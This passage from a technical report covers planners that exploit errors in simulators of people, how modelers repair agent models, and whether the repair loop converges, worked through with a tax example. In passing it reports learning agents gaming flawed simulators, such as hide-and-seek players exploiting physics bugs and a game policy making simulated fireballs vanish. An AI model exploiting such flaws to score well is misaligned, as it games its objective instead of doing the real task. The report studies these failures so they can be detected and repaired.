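After a trial or another check confirms an exploit, the modeler can make a small change or rebuild much of the agent model. The table lists five repairs, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Repair | Fault it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid or penalize the policy | None | The whole error |
| Correct a parameter | Parameter error | Wrong rules and missing responses |
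| Add behaviour observed under the exploit and refit | Parameter error, and a wrong rule if the model is flexible enough | Missing responses |
| Change the behavioural rule | Wrong rule, and a missing response if the new rule includes it | Anything the modeler hasn't thought of |
| Let simulated people re-optimize | Wrong rule that keeps behaviour fixed when the policy changes | Wrong preferences and missing options |

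The table leaves out coding errors because the only sound repair is to correct the code. The modeler should rule them out first. Suppose the code never deducts a rebate from the simulated treasury. Adjusting people's spending habits might make the totals match the data again, but the model would then have two errors that cancel out only under the current policy.

### Blocking the exploit

The quickest response is to forbid the policy or subtract a penalty from its score. In the tax example, where the planner chooses a rate of 0.85, the modeler could ban rates above 0.80. The planner would then choose 0.80, because simulated revenue keeps rising up to 0.85. Real revenue would be 35.8, up from 32.9 at 0.85. But the model's error would remain, since simulated people would earn 53.8 at the new rate while real people would earn 44.7. A ban on rates above 0.67 would lead the planner to the best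 policy, but the modeler would need to know the best rate already to choose that limit.

A ban does not repair the agent model, because it changes only which policies the planner may choose. Anyone who uses the same model to forecast revenue at 0.85 will still get the wrong number. Blocking can still be a sensible precaution before a policy is used on real people, and the penalty on unusual actions in the Taobao simulator did improve real sales.

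The planner can also find other exploits after one is blocked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which two teams learned by trial and error. The playing area had no edge, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and penalizing players for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls. Both tricks relied on flaws in the simulated physics that the earlier changes hadn't fixed.

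Another way to block exploits is to add noise, so that a policy can't depend on the simulator's exact errors. In an early example, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained neural networks to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, using 10,000 recorded rounds in which the player moved randomly. It then searched for a good policy inside the imitation. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

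Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imitation monsters never shot, and the resulting policy did slightly worse in the real game than random movement, which scored 210. The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the imitation. Higher temperatures added more noise and made the imitation too difficult to learn from.

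The neural networks were the same at every temperature, so the noise made their errors harder to exploit but didn't correct them. The researchers also needed the real game to find the best temperature. A modeler who can't test several policies on real people wouldn't know how much noise to add.

### Correcting a parameter

If the exploit depends on a wrong number, such as the infection rate in a pandemic model, the modeler can replace that number with a better measurement and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

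The modeler could try this in the tax example by making the line steeper. People earn 83.7 at the current rate of 0.30, and a trial shows that they earn 38.7 at a rate of 0.85. The line through these two points is about 108.2 − 81.7t. With this line, the planner chooses a rate of 0.66, which is almost exactly the best one.

This is partly luck, because the agent model is still wrong. At a tax rate of 0.66, it predicts earnings of 54.1, while real people would earn 58.1. It has also become less accurate near the current rate. It predicts that raising the tax from 0.30 to 0.40 would reduce earnings by 8.2, but the true figure is 6.2, which the old line predicted almost correctly.

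A slope of about −60 fits small changes around 0.30, but fitting the jump to 0.85 takes a slope of about −82. If a supposedly fixed number must change with the policy, the rule itself is probably wrong. A modeler can check for this by testing whether the correction worsens the fit to the older data.

### Adding new behaviour and refitting

The modeler can add the behaviour observed under the exploit to the data and re-estimate the whole agent model, instead of correcting one number by hand. This improves the data's coverage of the situations the planner exploited. If the model can take many shapes, as a neural network can, refitting may also correct a wrong rule. Refitting a linear model cannot make it follow a curved relationship, however much data the modeler adds.

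For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repairing the imitation in rounds. In each round, the player would use its current policy in the real game, the researchers would refit the imitation to the new recordings, and the search would start again inside it. They ran only one round, which was enough for their simple tasks. They also suggested rewarding the player for reaching parts of the real game that the imitation predicts badly, so that each round would produce more useful recordings.

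Refitting may not fix a model that leaves out one of the ways people respond to a policy. Suppose real taxpayers respond to a high rate partly by working less and partly by moving income into an untaxed account, but the model includes only the change in work. After refitting, the model may predict the lower revenue correctly but attribute all of the loss to reduced work. If the planner then tests a tax on those accounts, the model will predict no extra revenue, because its simulated taxpayers have no money in them.

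The new data may also be too noisy to determine how people behave. Wang (2026) encountered this problem in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over several steps. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a rule and the other responds, as when a government sets a tax and people decide how much to work. In Wang's game, a controller sets a quality target and a subsidy that makes computing seem cheaper. The agent responds by choosing how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed its prompts should be and how much to use tools. The controller learned its policy in a simulation of this process.

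Wang compared 630 simulated results with real ones. Average quality was similar, at 0.856 in simulation and 0.887 in reality, but the correlation between simulated and real quality was only 0.028. A planner needs the simulator to distinguish good responses from bad ones, and it had almost no ability to do so. The correlation was 0.355 for the number of tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. In separate tests, longer prompts could increase token use more than twentyfold, and promising the agent a large tool budget could lower quality by causing errors.

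To repair the payoffs, Wang fitted new predictors of cost and quality to 2,400 real responses. On held-out responses, the predictors explained about 91% of the variation in token use but only 43% of the variation in quality. Because quality remained hard to predict, Wang also restricted the agent's actions to ranges that had seemed safe in real tests. Before this, 79.7% of the main controller's recommended actions fell into ranges that Wang counted as traps. Afterwards none did, which was guaranteed because the permitted ranges exclude every trap.

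When Wang replayed past interactions, the restriction caused the controller to give too small a tool budget to 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed tools. An extra rule for coding reduced this to 1.0%, but the estimated token savings fell from 47.2% to 34.9%.

In a live test of 300 turns, divided among five strategies, the main repaired controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline. The difference in quality was too small to detect, which Wang notes is not proof of equal quality. The test didn't include the same controller without repairs, so it can't show how much the repairs helped. A second controller was tested both with and without repairs. Repair raised its quality from 0.82 to 0.90 but tripled its token use, to more than the baseline's. The controllers ran software agents, and another language model judged the quality of their work.

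### Changing the behavioural rule

If no set of parameters can fit both the old data and the new, the modeler needs a different rule. In the tax example, the modeler could replace the straight line with the curve A·(1 − t)ᵉ. Matching its height and slope to the data at 0.30 gives A = 100 and e = 0.5, so the curve predicts earnings of 38.7 at 0.85. This matches the trial result, and the planner moves to a rate of 0.67. The match is exact only because the example assumes real people follow a curve of this form. With real data, several curves might fit, and the modeler would want to check them at a rate not used in the repair.

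A modeler can also replace a fixed parameter with a function of the situation. *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) does this for walking robots. Ordinary simulators use constants for friction and motor strength, but real motors may weaken at high speed. In the paper, a neural network sets these values according to the robot's current state, and the standard equations of physics are kept for everything else. A second network scores how closely the simulated movements resemble recorded ones.

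In one test, the simulator initially had a hard floor, but the robot would have to walk on a soft one. The researchers had little access to robots in 2020, so they used a second simulator in place of the real world. After being repaired with less than ten minutes of data from the soft floor, the first simulator produced a much better walking policy, even though nobody had programmed a model of soft floors.

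The same division could work in an economic model. The modeler would keep the parts that are known exactly, such as household budgets and the tax code, and let the strength of people's response vary with their income and the tax rate.

A flexible function alone can't repair a missing response. To include untaxed accounts, the modeler has to give simulated people the option of using them, decide what using them costs, and find data on how often real people do it. The modeler also has to recheck the existing parameters. If the old model attributed all lost revenue to reduced work, its people are already too sensitive to taxes, and adding the accounts without correcting this would count part of the loss twice.

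### Letting simulated people re-optimize

The most fundamental repair replaces the agents' fixed rules with goals, so that they recalculate their best response each time the planner proposes a policy. This addresses the Lucas critique because the agents' behavior can change with the policy. For example, a simulated firm told that a tax credit will soon end can rush to invest without the modeler programming that response.

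The tax example shows what this can and can't do. Suppose that real people choose their earnings z to maximize their take-home pay minus the cost of their effort:

(1 − t)·z − z³/30,000

The best choice is z = 100·√(1 − t), which is what real people choose in the example. The simulated people on the straight line naively keep working even when the tax takes everything. If the modeler replaces them with people who maximize the expression above, the error disappears at every tax rate.

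But suppose the modeler assumes that the cost of effort rises with the fourth power of earnings, and scales it so that people still earn 83.7 at the current rate. These people also stop working at a rate of 1.00, so they pass the check that the straight line failed, but they respond too weakly to taxes. As a result, the planner chooses a rate of 0.75 and expects to raise 44.5, when real revenue would be 37.5. Optimizing their behavior again won't help, because it is already optimal for the wrong preferences. The modeler needs evidence about people's preferences, such as how earnings change after a small change in the tax rate.

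Re-optimizing the agents can't add actions that the model lacks either. The workers in *The AI Economist* could learn to time their income, but they couldn't learn to hide it, because the game had no account to hide it in.

Making the simulated people optimize may introduce new errors. Real people have limited time and attention, so they miss opportunities that a simulated person finds after millions of attempts. Simulated people who optimize can also exploit faults in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek players did. If a coding error lets a worker sell the same house twice, workers who learn by trial and error may organize all their work around doing so. The modeler would then have to find out whether an exploit came from the planner's policy or from the workers.

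In the theory in Wang's study, the agent responds again whenever the controller changes its policy, but the training leaves this response out. Wang first fitted a model of the agent's responses, then froze it while the controller learned. The frozen model can react to different targets and subsidies, but it doesn't learn when the controller adopts an unfamiliar strategy.

### Automating the search and the repair

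A modeler who repairs by hand has to decide where to collect new data. Dann and colleagues automate this decision, as well as the refitting, for simulators that learn from data. They look for the simulator whose largest value gap is as small as possible:

min over M̂ of max over π of | V(π, M) − V(π, M̂) |

Here π is a policy, and V(π, M) and V(π, M̂) are its values in the real system M and the simulator M̂. The formula describes a contest between two algorithms, an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap between these values and a learner that changes the simulator to reduce that gap.

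Measuring the gap directly would mean trying every policy in the real system. Dann and colleagues replace this with an easier problem, which they call the Error-MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a problem where someone repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The Error-MDP has the same situations and actions as the real system, with the same results, but its reward is the simulator's one-step error, the distance between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what actually happens. A policy earns a high total reward by going to the situations where the simulator is most wrong and staying there.

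Under certain smoothness conditions, the two problems are related by

largest value gap ≤ γ · L · highest total reward in the Error-MDP

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future steps count, and L measures how sharply a policy's simulated value can change between similar situations. If no policy can accumulate much error, none has a large value gap.

The paper calls this relationship a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a policy that accumulates a large error may have no value gap. For example, if the simulator leaves out the static on a television, an adversary that looks only for one-step errors could keep watching the static, even if this produces no value gap.

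In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs a data-collecting policy in the real system and records each situation, each action and what happened next.
2. It trains a critic, a neural network that scores outcomes, to give real outcomes higher scores than simulated ones. The critic must give similar outcomes similar scores, so the difference between the average scores indicates how large the simulator's error is.
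3. It adjusts the simulator so that its outcomes receive higher scores, which makes them harder to distinguish from real ones.
4. It trains the data-collecting policy to seek situations where the critic finds a large error, and returns to the first step.

If the critic overestimates the error somewhere, the policy goes there and collects real data, which helps correct the critic. Dann and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of the process converges.

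They made two changes to the method for their tests of policy training. One was to reward the data-collecting policy for doing the real task well, as well as for finding errors. Otherwise, it might study how a robot moves after falling over, which is of little use for teaching it to walk. In the tax example, an adversary that looked only for errors in predicted earnings would choose a rate of 1.00, where the error is largest. If real revenue counted equally, it would choose 0.84, close to the planner's 0.85. The rates are similar because the planner maximizes simulated value, which is real value plus the value gap. Unlike the planner, the data-collecting policy is also rewarded for finding errors that make a policy look worse than it is.

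The other change was to fit a second simulator to the collected data by a standard statistical method and use it as the final version. The contest with the critic therefore determined which data to collect, and the refit repaired the model. This automates the table's method of adding new behaviour and refitting. It can correct a wrong rule because neural networks are flexible, but it can't represent actions that nobody recorded.

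Dann and colleagues first tested the simulators' accuracy on five control tasks: a pendulum, a robotic arm and three simulated bodies that hop, swim or run. The initial data deliberately contained few examples from sensitive regions, where small differences have large effects, such as when a foot hits the ground. Compared with a simulator fitted only to the initial data, the algorithm reduced the error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error also fell in every task except the pendulum. There, error fell from 0.178 to 0.081 in the sensitive region but rose elsewhere, which raised the average from 0.055 to 0.076.

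Since the baseline received no new data, part of the improvement may have come from having more data of any kind. A repair can also give difficult cases too much weight. In the hopping task, the error in sensitive regions was 0.119 when newly collected examples could count up to ten times as much as ordinary ones, but 0.077 when the limit was three times.

A second experiment made a fairer comparison. Both methods could take a million steps in the real environment, but the baseline collected data with a policy trained only to do the task well. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator and tested them in the real environment. Policies trained in the algorithm's simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed in three. Data from successful behaviour evidently didn't cover everything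 a new policy would try while learning. The baseline improved its policy in the real environment, so unlike a planner that looks for bugs, it had no simulator errors to exploit.

These results are about physical dynamics rather than people, and even the "real" environments were physics programs. The method also assumes that it can sample the real system at will. In the accuracy tests, it could sample the outcome of any action in any situation, but a modeler can't put a household into a chosen state of debt and unemployment to see what it does next. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting existing records when new sampling is impossible, but they didn't test this. Unlike the laws governing a pendulum, people's behavior may also change over repeated trials. For example, people who have lived through one experimental tax may respond differently to the next.

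## Does the loop converge in theory?

After a repair, the planner searches the corrected simulator and may come back with another exploit. If the loop runs for long enough, it can converge in three different ways:

- The planner settles, meaning that it chooses the same policy again after every repair.
- The value gap closes, meaning that the simulated outcome of the planner's policy equals its real outcome.
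- The planner finds the best policy, meaning that no other policy it could choose has a better real outcome.

A loop can achieve one of these without the others. If the modeler never repaired the straight-line tax model, the planner would settle immediately at a rate of 0.85, with a value gap of 10.3. The shop that keeps ordering 10 items has no value gap, but it would earn more if it ordered 16.

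### The tax example, round by round

The simulated people in the tax example earn a − b·t at tax rate t, where a is the height of the line at a rate of zero and b is its steepness. Simulated revenue is therefore a·t − b·t², which peaks at

t = a / (2b)

If this exceeds 1, the planner chooses 1, the highest possible rate. The first line had a = 101.6 and b = 59.8, so the planner chose 0.85. Real people earn 100·√(1 − t), or 38.7 at that rate. The best rate is 0.67, which raises 38.5 in revenue. The planner's next rate depends on how the modeler refits the line.

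One option is to use the correction from the previous section, the line 108.2 − 81.7t through the observations at 0.30 and 0.85. The planner then chooses t = 108.2 / 163.4 = 0.66, where real revenue is 38.5. The value gap remains because the line predicts revenue of only 35.8.

Suppose the modeler adds the observation at 0.66 and fits the line that comes closest to all three points. The planner then chooses 0.68, and after a fourth observation it chooses 0.69. As observations accumulate near the planner's choice, the line passes closer to them and the gap shrinks. The rate approaches 0.71, where real revenue is 38.3, slightly less than after the first repair.

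Another option is to trust the original steepness of 59.8 and only shift the line up or down to match the latest observation:

- At 0.85, real people earn 38.7, so a = 38.7 + 59.8 × 0.85 = 89.5. The planner chooses 89.5 / 119.5 = 0.75.
- At 0.75, they earn 50.1, so a = 94.9 and the planner chooses 0.79.
- At 0.79, they earn 45.4, so a = 92.9 and the planner chooses 0.78, where it stays.

At a tax rate of 0.78, simulated and real people both earn 46.7, and both treasuries collect 36.5. Every later check at this rate will therefore pass, even though a rate of 0.67 would raise 2.0 more.

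A modeler who does the same with a steepness of 30 never reaches even that point. The observation at 0.85 gives a = 38.7 + 25.5 = 64.2. Since 64.2 / 60 is more than 1, the planner chooses a rate of 1. Real people then earn nothing, so a = 0 + 30 = 30 and the planner chooses 0.5. At that rate they earn 70.7, so a = 70.7 + 15 = 85.7 and the planner returns to 1. It alternates between the two rates forever. At a rate of 1, the simulator predicts revenue of 55.7, but the real treasury collects nothing. At 0.5, it predicts 7.5, but the treasury collects 35.4.

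The modeler could also run trials at two nearby rates in each round to measure the steepness, then fit the line to both the height and the steepness at the planner's latest choice. For this curve, a line fitted at rate t makes the planner choose 1 − t/2 next. The planner's choice goes from 0.85 to 0.58, 0.71 and 0.64, and its distance from the best rate halves each time.

| What the modeler fits | Rates the planner chooses | Final value gap | Final real revenue |
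|---|---|---|---|
| Line closest to all observations | 0.85, 0.66, 0.68, 0.69, … 0.71 | 0 | 38.3 |
| Latest height, steepness fixed at 59.8 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.79, 0.78 | 0 | 36.5 |
| Latest height, steepness fixed at 30 | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, … | 55.7 or −27.9 | 0 or 35.4 |
| Latest height and steepness | 0.85, 0.58, 0.71, 0.64, … 0.67 | 0 | 38.5 |

A closed value gap shows that the model is right about the planner's policy. Finding the best policy also requires predicting the effect of small changes to that policy. At a rate of 0.78, real earnings fall by about 1.07 for each percentage point of extra tax, but the fixed-slope line predicts a fall of 0.6, so the planner doesn't lower the rate. Checking the model only at the planner's own policy will never reveal this error.

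### Why some loops settle and others oscillate

Researchers have studied repeated refitting under the name of performative prediction, which covers predictions that change the behaviour they describe. A traffic forecast, for instance, may send drivers down a different road. The basic method is to deploy a model, see how people behave, refit the model to that behaviour and deploy it again. In symbols, if θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the behaviour that follows when someone deploys it, then

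next θ = the θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ))

where Risk is the model's average error on those data. For the loop in this report, θ describes the agent model, and deploying it means letting the planner optimize against it and trying the resulting policy on real people. If refitting leaves θ unchanged, the planner has no reason to move and has reached a stable policy.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a condition under which this process settles:

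ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far people's behaviour moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. If the condition holds, meaning that people don't react too strongly to the model, refitting converges to a unique stable point from any start.

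The condition explains the two loops with a fixed steepness. Suppose the modeler raises the line by 1. The planner's rate goes up by 1/(2b), and real earnings fall in response. If s is the steepness of the real curve at that rate, the next fitted line moves by

½ − s / (2b)

For a line fitted by least squares, γ and β are equal, so the loop settles if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which is true whenever the real response is less than three times as steep as the line. At a rate of 0.78, the real steepness is 107, which is 1.8 times the line's 59.8, and the factor is −0.4. Each round moves the planner to the other side of the stable rate, at about 40% of its previous distance. If the line's steepness were 30, simulation and reality would agree at a rate of 0.92. The real curve is six times as steep as the line there and the factor is −2.5, so the planner would move further away each round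 until it hit the upper limit.

A loop that converges may still need many rounds. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes the convergence as linear, meaning the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.4, the tax planner gets within 0.001 of its stable rate five rounds after choosing 0.85. A factor of 0.9 would require about 40 rounds, and each round involves a trial with real people. The planner never reaches the stable rate exactly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that in practice people stop once the updates fall below a chosen threshold.

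According to the same survey, the guarantee requires all three assumptions: strong curvature of the error, smoothness, and a weak enough reaction. A loop can still settle when they don't all hold, as the tax example shows. The real response becomes infinitely steep as the rate approaches 1, so the condition doesn't hold everywhere, but the planner with the steeper line never chooses a rate near 1. Other problems have no stable point to converge to. In a toy problem of this kind from the 2020 paper, refitting alternates between 1 and 0, while the best answer is ½.

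Keeping the datasets from earlier rounds can reduce oscillation in the loop. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that methods that combine these datasets reach a stable point for a broader class of problems. These methods can also converge faster than any rate that can be guaranteed for refitting to the latest data alone.

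In the tax example, a modeler with a line of steepness 30 could set its height by averaging over all observations so far, including those at 0.30 and 0.85. The planner would then choose 1, 1, 0.90 and 0.92, and stay at about 0.92. The loop settles and the value gap closes, but the treasury collects only 25.6, compared with 25.1 before anyone ran a planner. While the planner was still oscillating, the treasury collected 35.4 in every other round. A modeler who records real outcomes can go back to the best policy tried so far, whether or not the loop has settled.

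### Pooling the data from every round

A stable policy can be a bad one, so a useful guarantee has to compare the planner's policy with its rivals. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for control problems, such as flying a helicopter. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The planner finds a good policy for the current model.
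2. The modeler collects new data from the real system. Half come from running the planner's policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights.
3. The modeler refits the model to all the data from all rounds.

At the end, the modeler uses either the policy that performed best in reality or a mixture, which picks one of the policies at random for each run. Let J be a policy's real cost, so that lower is better. For any rival policy π′,

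J(best policy found) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + c · H · (model error + regret)

Planning error is the performance lost because the planner optimizes imperfectly. Model error is the smallest average error that any model of the chosen type could achieve on the pooled data, and it is zero if the chosen type includes the true model. Regret is how much worse, on average, the models fitted over the rounds predicted than the best single model would have. It shrinks towards zero, typically in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds.

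The number c measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the rival policy visits a situation to how often the exploration data include it. H converts errors in single steps into errors in total cost, and it can be large. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 and future costs count 5% less with every step, so the total can't exceed 20. Then H is 380. With c = 2 and a model error of only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2, the policy's total cost could still be 7.6 higher than its rival's. This kind of guarantee is more useful for understanding what matters than for predicting how well a particular loop will do.

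If the modeler fits the model only once and lets the planner optimize it, the bound also depends on how well the data cover the policy that the planner will choose. Nobody knows that policy in advance, and it may well lead to situations with little data. Running the planner's policy and adding the results to the data removes this term from the bound, which is the mathematical case for using a planner to find bugs.

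The data must still cover the rival policy. As Ross and Bagnell point out, the method can't be expected to compete with policies that spend most of their time where data are rarely collected. A planner won't collect those data if the model underestimates how well the policies that lead there perform, so they have to come from exploration. Ross and Bagnell keep exploration at half of each round's data because otherwise refitting could sacrifice accuracy on the exploration data for a slightly better fit to the planner's own policies. Similarly, the pooled line in the tax example drifted from 0.66 to 0.71 because the observations at 0.30 and 0.85 became an ever smaller share of the total.

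The experiments used a simulated helicopter in place of the real system. In one task, the helicopter had to hover despite a control delay that the linear model couldn't represent. The method learned to hover well with each of three sources of exploration data, whereas fitting the model only to exploration data worked with just one of them. An earlier method that used an expert's flights only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped.

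The guarantee also implies that if the loop fails to find a good policy despite enough rounds, competent planning and good exploration data, no model of the chosen type fits the pooled data. The modeler then needs a different type of model, and more rounds won't help. For example, a modeler fitting straight lines would need another type of model after seeing that no line passes near the observations at 0.30, 0.66 and 0.85.

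The last policy often does as well as the best one, but Ross and Bagnell guarantee that it is good only if successive policies eventually lead to much the same situations.

### How many errors are there to find?

If the true model is among the candidates, each failed prediction can eliminate some of the wrong ones. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun et al., 2018) relates the amount of data this takes to the witness rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways that running a policy can expose a wrong model. The lower the witness rank, the fewer rounds the planner needs before its predictions are accurate.

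In the simple case of the tax example, if the modeler knows that people follow a curve of the form A·(1 − t)ᵉ, exact trials at two different rates determine both A and e. The planner then finds the best of infinitely many rates. The number of trials needed depends on how much the modeler doesn't know about people, and hardly at all on the number of possible policies.

Sun and colleagues show that the witness rank is small in several kinds of problem, including ones where each part of a situation depends on only a few other parts. In some of these, a broad class of model-free methods needs exponentially more data. An economy might have this structure if each household's decisions depend mainly on its own income and taxes. However, nobody can verify that the true model of a population is on the modeler's list, and if it isn't, the process may eventually eliminate every candidate.

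### Loops that end after a finite number of repairs

Software engineers have a stricter standard for neural networks that must never break a safety rule. In counterexample-guided repair, a program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that makes the network break the rule. A repair program then adjusts the network to obey the rule on every counterexample found so far, while still doing its normal job as well as possible. The two programs alternate until the verifier proves that no counterexamples are left. A planner acts like the verifier, and an exploit resembles a counterexample.

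Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask whether this process always stops. When it does, the result is the best model that obeys the rule. Whether it stops depends on the model and the verifier:

| Case | Does repair always stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear models, with a linear rule and a bounded range of inputs | Yes |
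| Single artificial neurons of common types, under similar conditions | Yes |
| Neural networks with a bounded range of inputs | Unknown |
| Neural networks with an unbounded range of inputs | Not always |
| Any model, if the verifier returns just any counterexample | Not always |

The loop provably converges for linear models. A linear model's worst violation is always at a corner of the allowed input range, and there are finitely many corners, so repair must eventually run out of new counterexamples. A neural network's worst violation can be anywhere inside the range and can move after each repair, so whether the loop converges for neural networks, the case of most practical interest, is still an open question.

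If the range is unbounded, the search can keep producing larger values forever. In one of their examples, the repaired parameter has to exceed every earlier counterexample by at least 1, and the verifier can always return a larger one. Tax rates have natural limits, but subsidies may not. A modeler can avoid this particular failure by capping what the planner may choose.

The last row of the table matters most for planners. Boetius and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has a single parameter θ and outputs θ − x for an input x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair should keep θ as close to zero as possible. If the verifier looks for the worst violation, it returns x = 1, the repair sets θ = 1, and the loop ends. But if the verifier stops at the first violation it finds, it could return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on towards ½. Each repair raises θ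 just enough to remove the latest violation, so θ never passes ½ and the model never becomes safe, even though every round fixes a real error.

The proofs that repair stops rely on finding the largest error each time. A planner returns the policy with the highest simulated value, which may not have the largest error, so the proofs don't apply to it, even for a linear agent model. This may matter less in practice. In experiments on networks for tasks such as recognizing digits and controlling aircraft, repair with arbitrary counterexamples worked without obvious problems. For the larger networks, it was usually faster than repair with the worst violations, because those took so long to find. But each round of a modeler's loop may require another experiment with people, while a verifier checks a written rule on a computer.

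A planner's loop must end if the planner has a finite list of policies and every repair makes the model permanently correct about the policy just tested. The planner can then propose each policy as an exploit at most once. This limit isn't much use for a realistic tax schedule, since seven brackets with rates in steps of five percentage points already allow about 1.8 billion schedules. A straight-line model can't meet the repair condition, because correcting it at one rate usually makes it wrong at another. Even when such a loop ends, only the tested policies are sure to have no value gap, so an untested policy that the model underrates may still be better.

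### Guarantees for simulators trained against an adversary

Dann and colleagues prove a result for each of the three kinds of convergence in loops where an adversary looks for a simulator's errors and a learner corrects them. These loops include the algorithm described in the previous section.

Their Theorem 3 concerns the value gap. In each of T rounds, the adversary picks a policy and the learner produces a simulator. The theorem allows any sequence of policies, so a planner could choose them. The learner's loss is large when its simulator gives a low probability to what really happens. If R is the largest reward in a single step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future steps count, then

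average value gap ≤ γR / (1 − γ)^(3/2) · √( ½ · (L\* + Regret / T) )

L\* is the lowest average loss that any one simulator in the learner's class could have achieved on the data from all T policies. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that simulator's total loss. If Regret / T shrinks to zero, the learner's average loss approaches L\*. Refitting to only the latest observation doesn't guarantee this. For example, with a steepness of 30, the tax planner's gap averages 41.8 in size however long the loop runs.

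L\* is the error floor, and the formula sets it higher than necessary. The loss has two parts, the mismatch between simulated and real probabilities and the randomness of real behaviour. The formula contains the whole loss, although Dann and colleagues describe the floor as the mismatch. Their proof first subtracts the randomness, then drops that term because the bound remains valid without it. As a result, the bound doesn't fall to zero even for a perfect simulator, unless real behaviour is completely predictable.

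Suppose real people decide whether to work by tossing a fair coin each period, and the simulator has exactly the right odds. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10, so no value gap can exceed 10, but the theorem's bound is about 53. If the proof kept the subtracted term, only the mismatch would remain in the floor, and the bound would be zero for this simulator. This applies when outcomes are discrete. For continuous outcomes, where the randomness term can be negative, Dann and colleagues work with the mismatch directly.

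The bound also shrinks slowly. With standard learning methods, the part due to regret falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Dann and colleagues attribute the slow rate to fitting by likelihood, which does not penalize errors according to how they affect a policy's value. They argue that directly minimizing a more relevant distance would halve it in only four times as many rounds.

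Theorem 10 covers every policy of interest at once, including those the planner never proposes. It applies to the average of the simulators from all rounds, written P̄, and compares it with the real system P:

largest value gap of P̄ ≤ γ · L · κ · (J̄ + ε)

The critic is the network that compares real and simulated outcomes. J̄ is the average error it detects over the rounds, and ε allows for errors it misses. L limits how sharply a policy's simulated value can change between similar situations. The coverage constant κ is the largest ratio between how often any policy of interest visits a situation and how often the data in any round include it. If some policy leads people into debt 20 times as often as the data show, κ is at least 20. If the data include no one in debt, κ is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

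A bound on every policy's gap also bounds the planner's loss relative to the best policy. As shown earlier, this loss is at most the gap of the planner's policy minus the gap of the best policy, so if every gap is at most g in absolute value, the loss is at most 2g. This is the strongest kind of convergence, but Theorem 10 guarantees it only if J̄ is small, and doesn't prove that J̄ will become small.

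Theorem 11 is about settling. It treats the loop as a game with the payoff

G(P̂, d) = average error of simulator P̂ on data distribution d − λ · (distance of d from a prior distribution)

One player chooses simulators to make G small. The other chooses where to collect data to make G large, and λ sets how much it pays for moving away from the prior. If both use methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average choices P̄ and d̄ satisfy

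max over d of G(P̄, d) − min over P̂ of G(P̂, d̄) ≤ (learner's regret + data collector's regret) / T

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so eventually neither player can gain much by changing its average choice. But the individual choices may keep changing. For example, a planner could alternate between two tax rates forever while its average stays the same. A government that adopts the average of the two rates can't expect to collect the average of their revenues.

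For every simulated step, the averaged simulator picks one of the T simulators at random and uses its prediction. To run it, the modeler would have to store all the old versions, including the early ones with known exploits. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks is simpler, but it doesn't generally give the average of their predictions.

Theorem 11 relies on convexity, roughly meaning that the error has a single valley, so a learner moving downhill doesn't get stuck. This holds when the learner adjusts the predicted probabilities themselves. Dann and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of likelihood that it fails when the learner adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which is how they built the simulators in their experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results of those experiments, which are evidence about the method in control tasks. All three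 theorems also assume that the learner can keep drawing new samples from a real system that stays the same.

Even a loop that meets every condition can't do better than its best available model. In the tax example, no straight line keeps the revenue gap below about 8 at every rate between 0 and 1. The closest line is roughly 154.3 − 146.3t. At the old rate of 0.30, it predicts earnings of 110 where real people earn 83.7, because limiting the errors at high rates makes it less accurate there. A planner using it would choose a rate of 0.53 and raise 36.3. The line through the first two observations is wrong by more than 26 at a rate of 1, but it led the planner to a rate that raised 38.5.

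## What happened when such loops were run?

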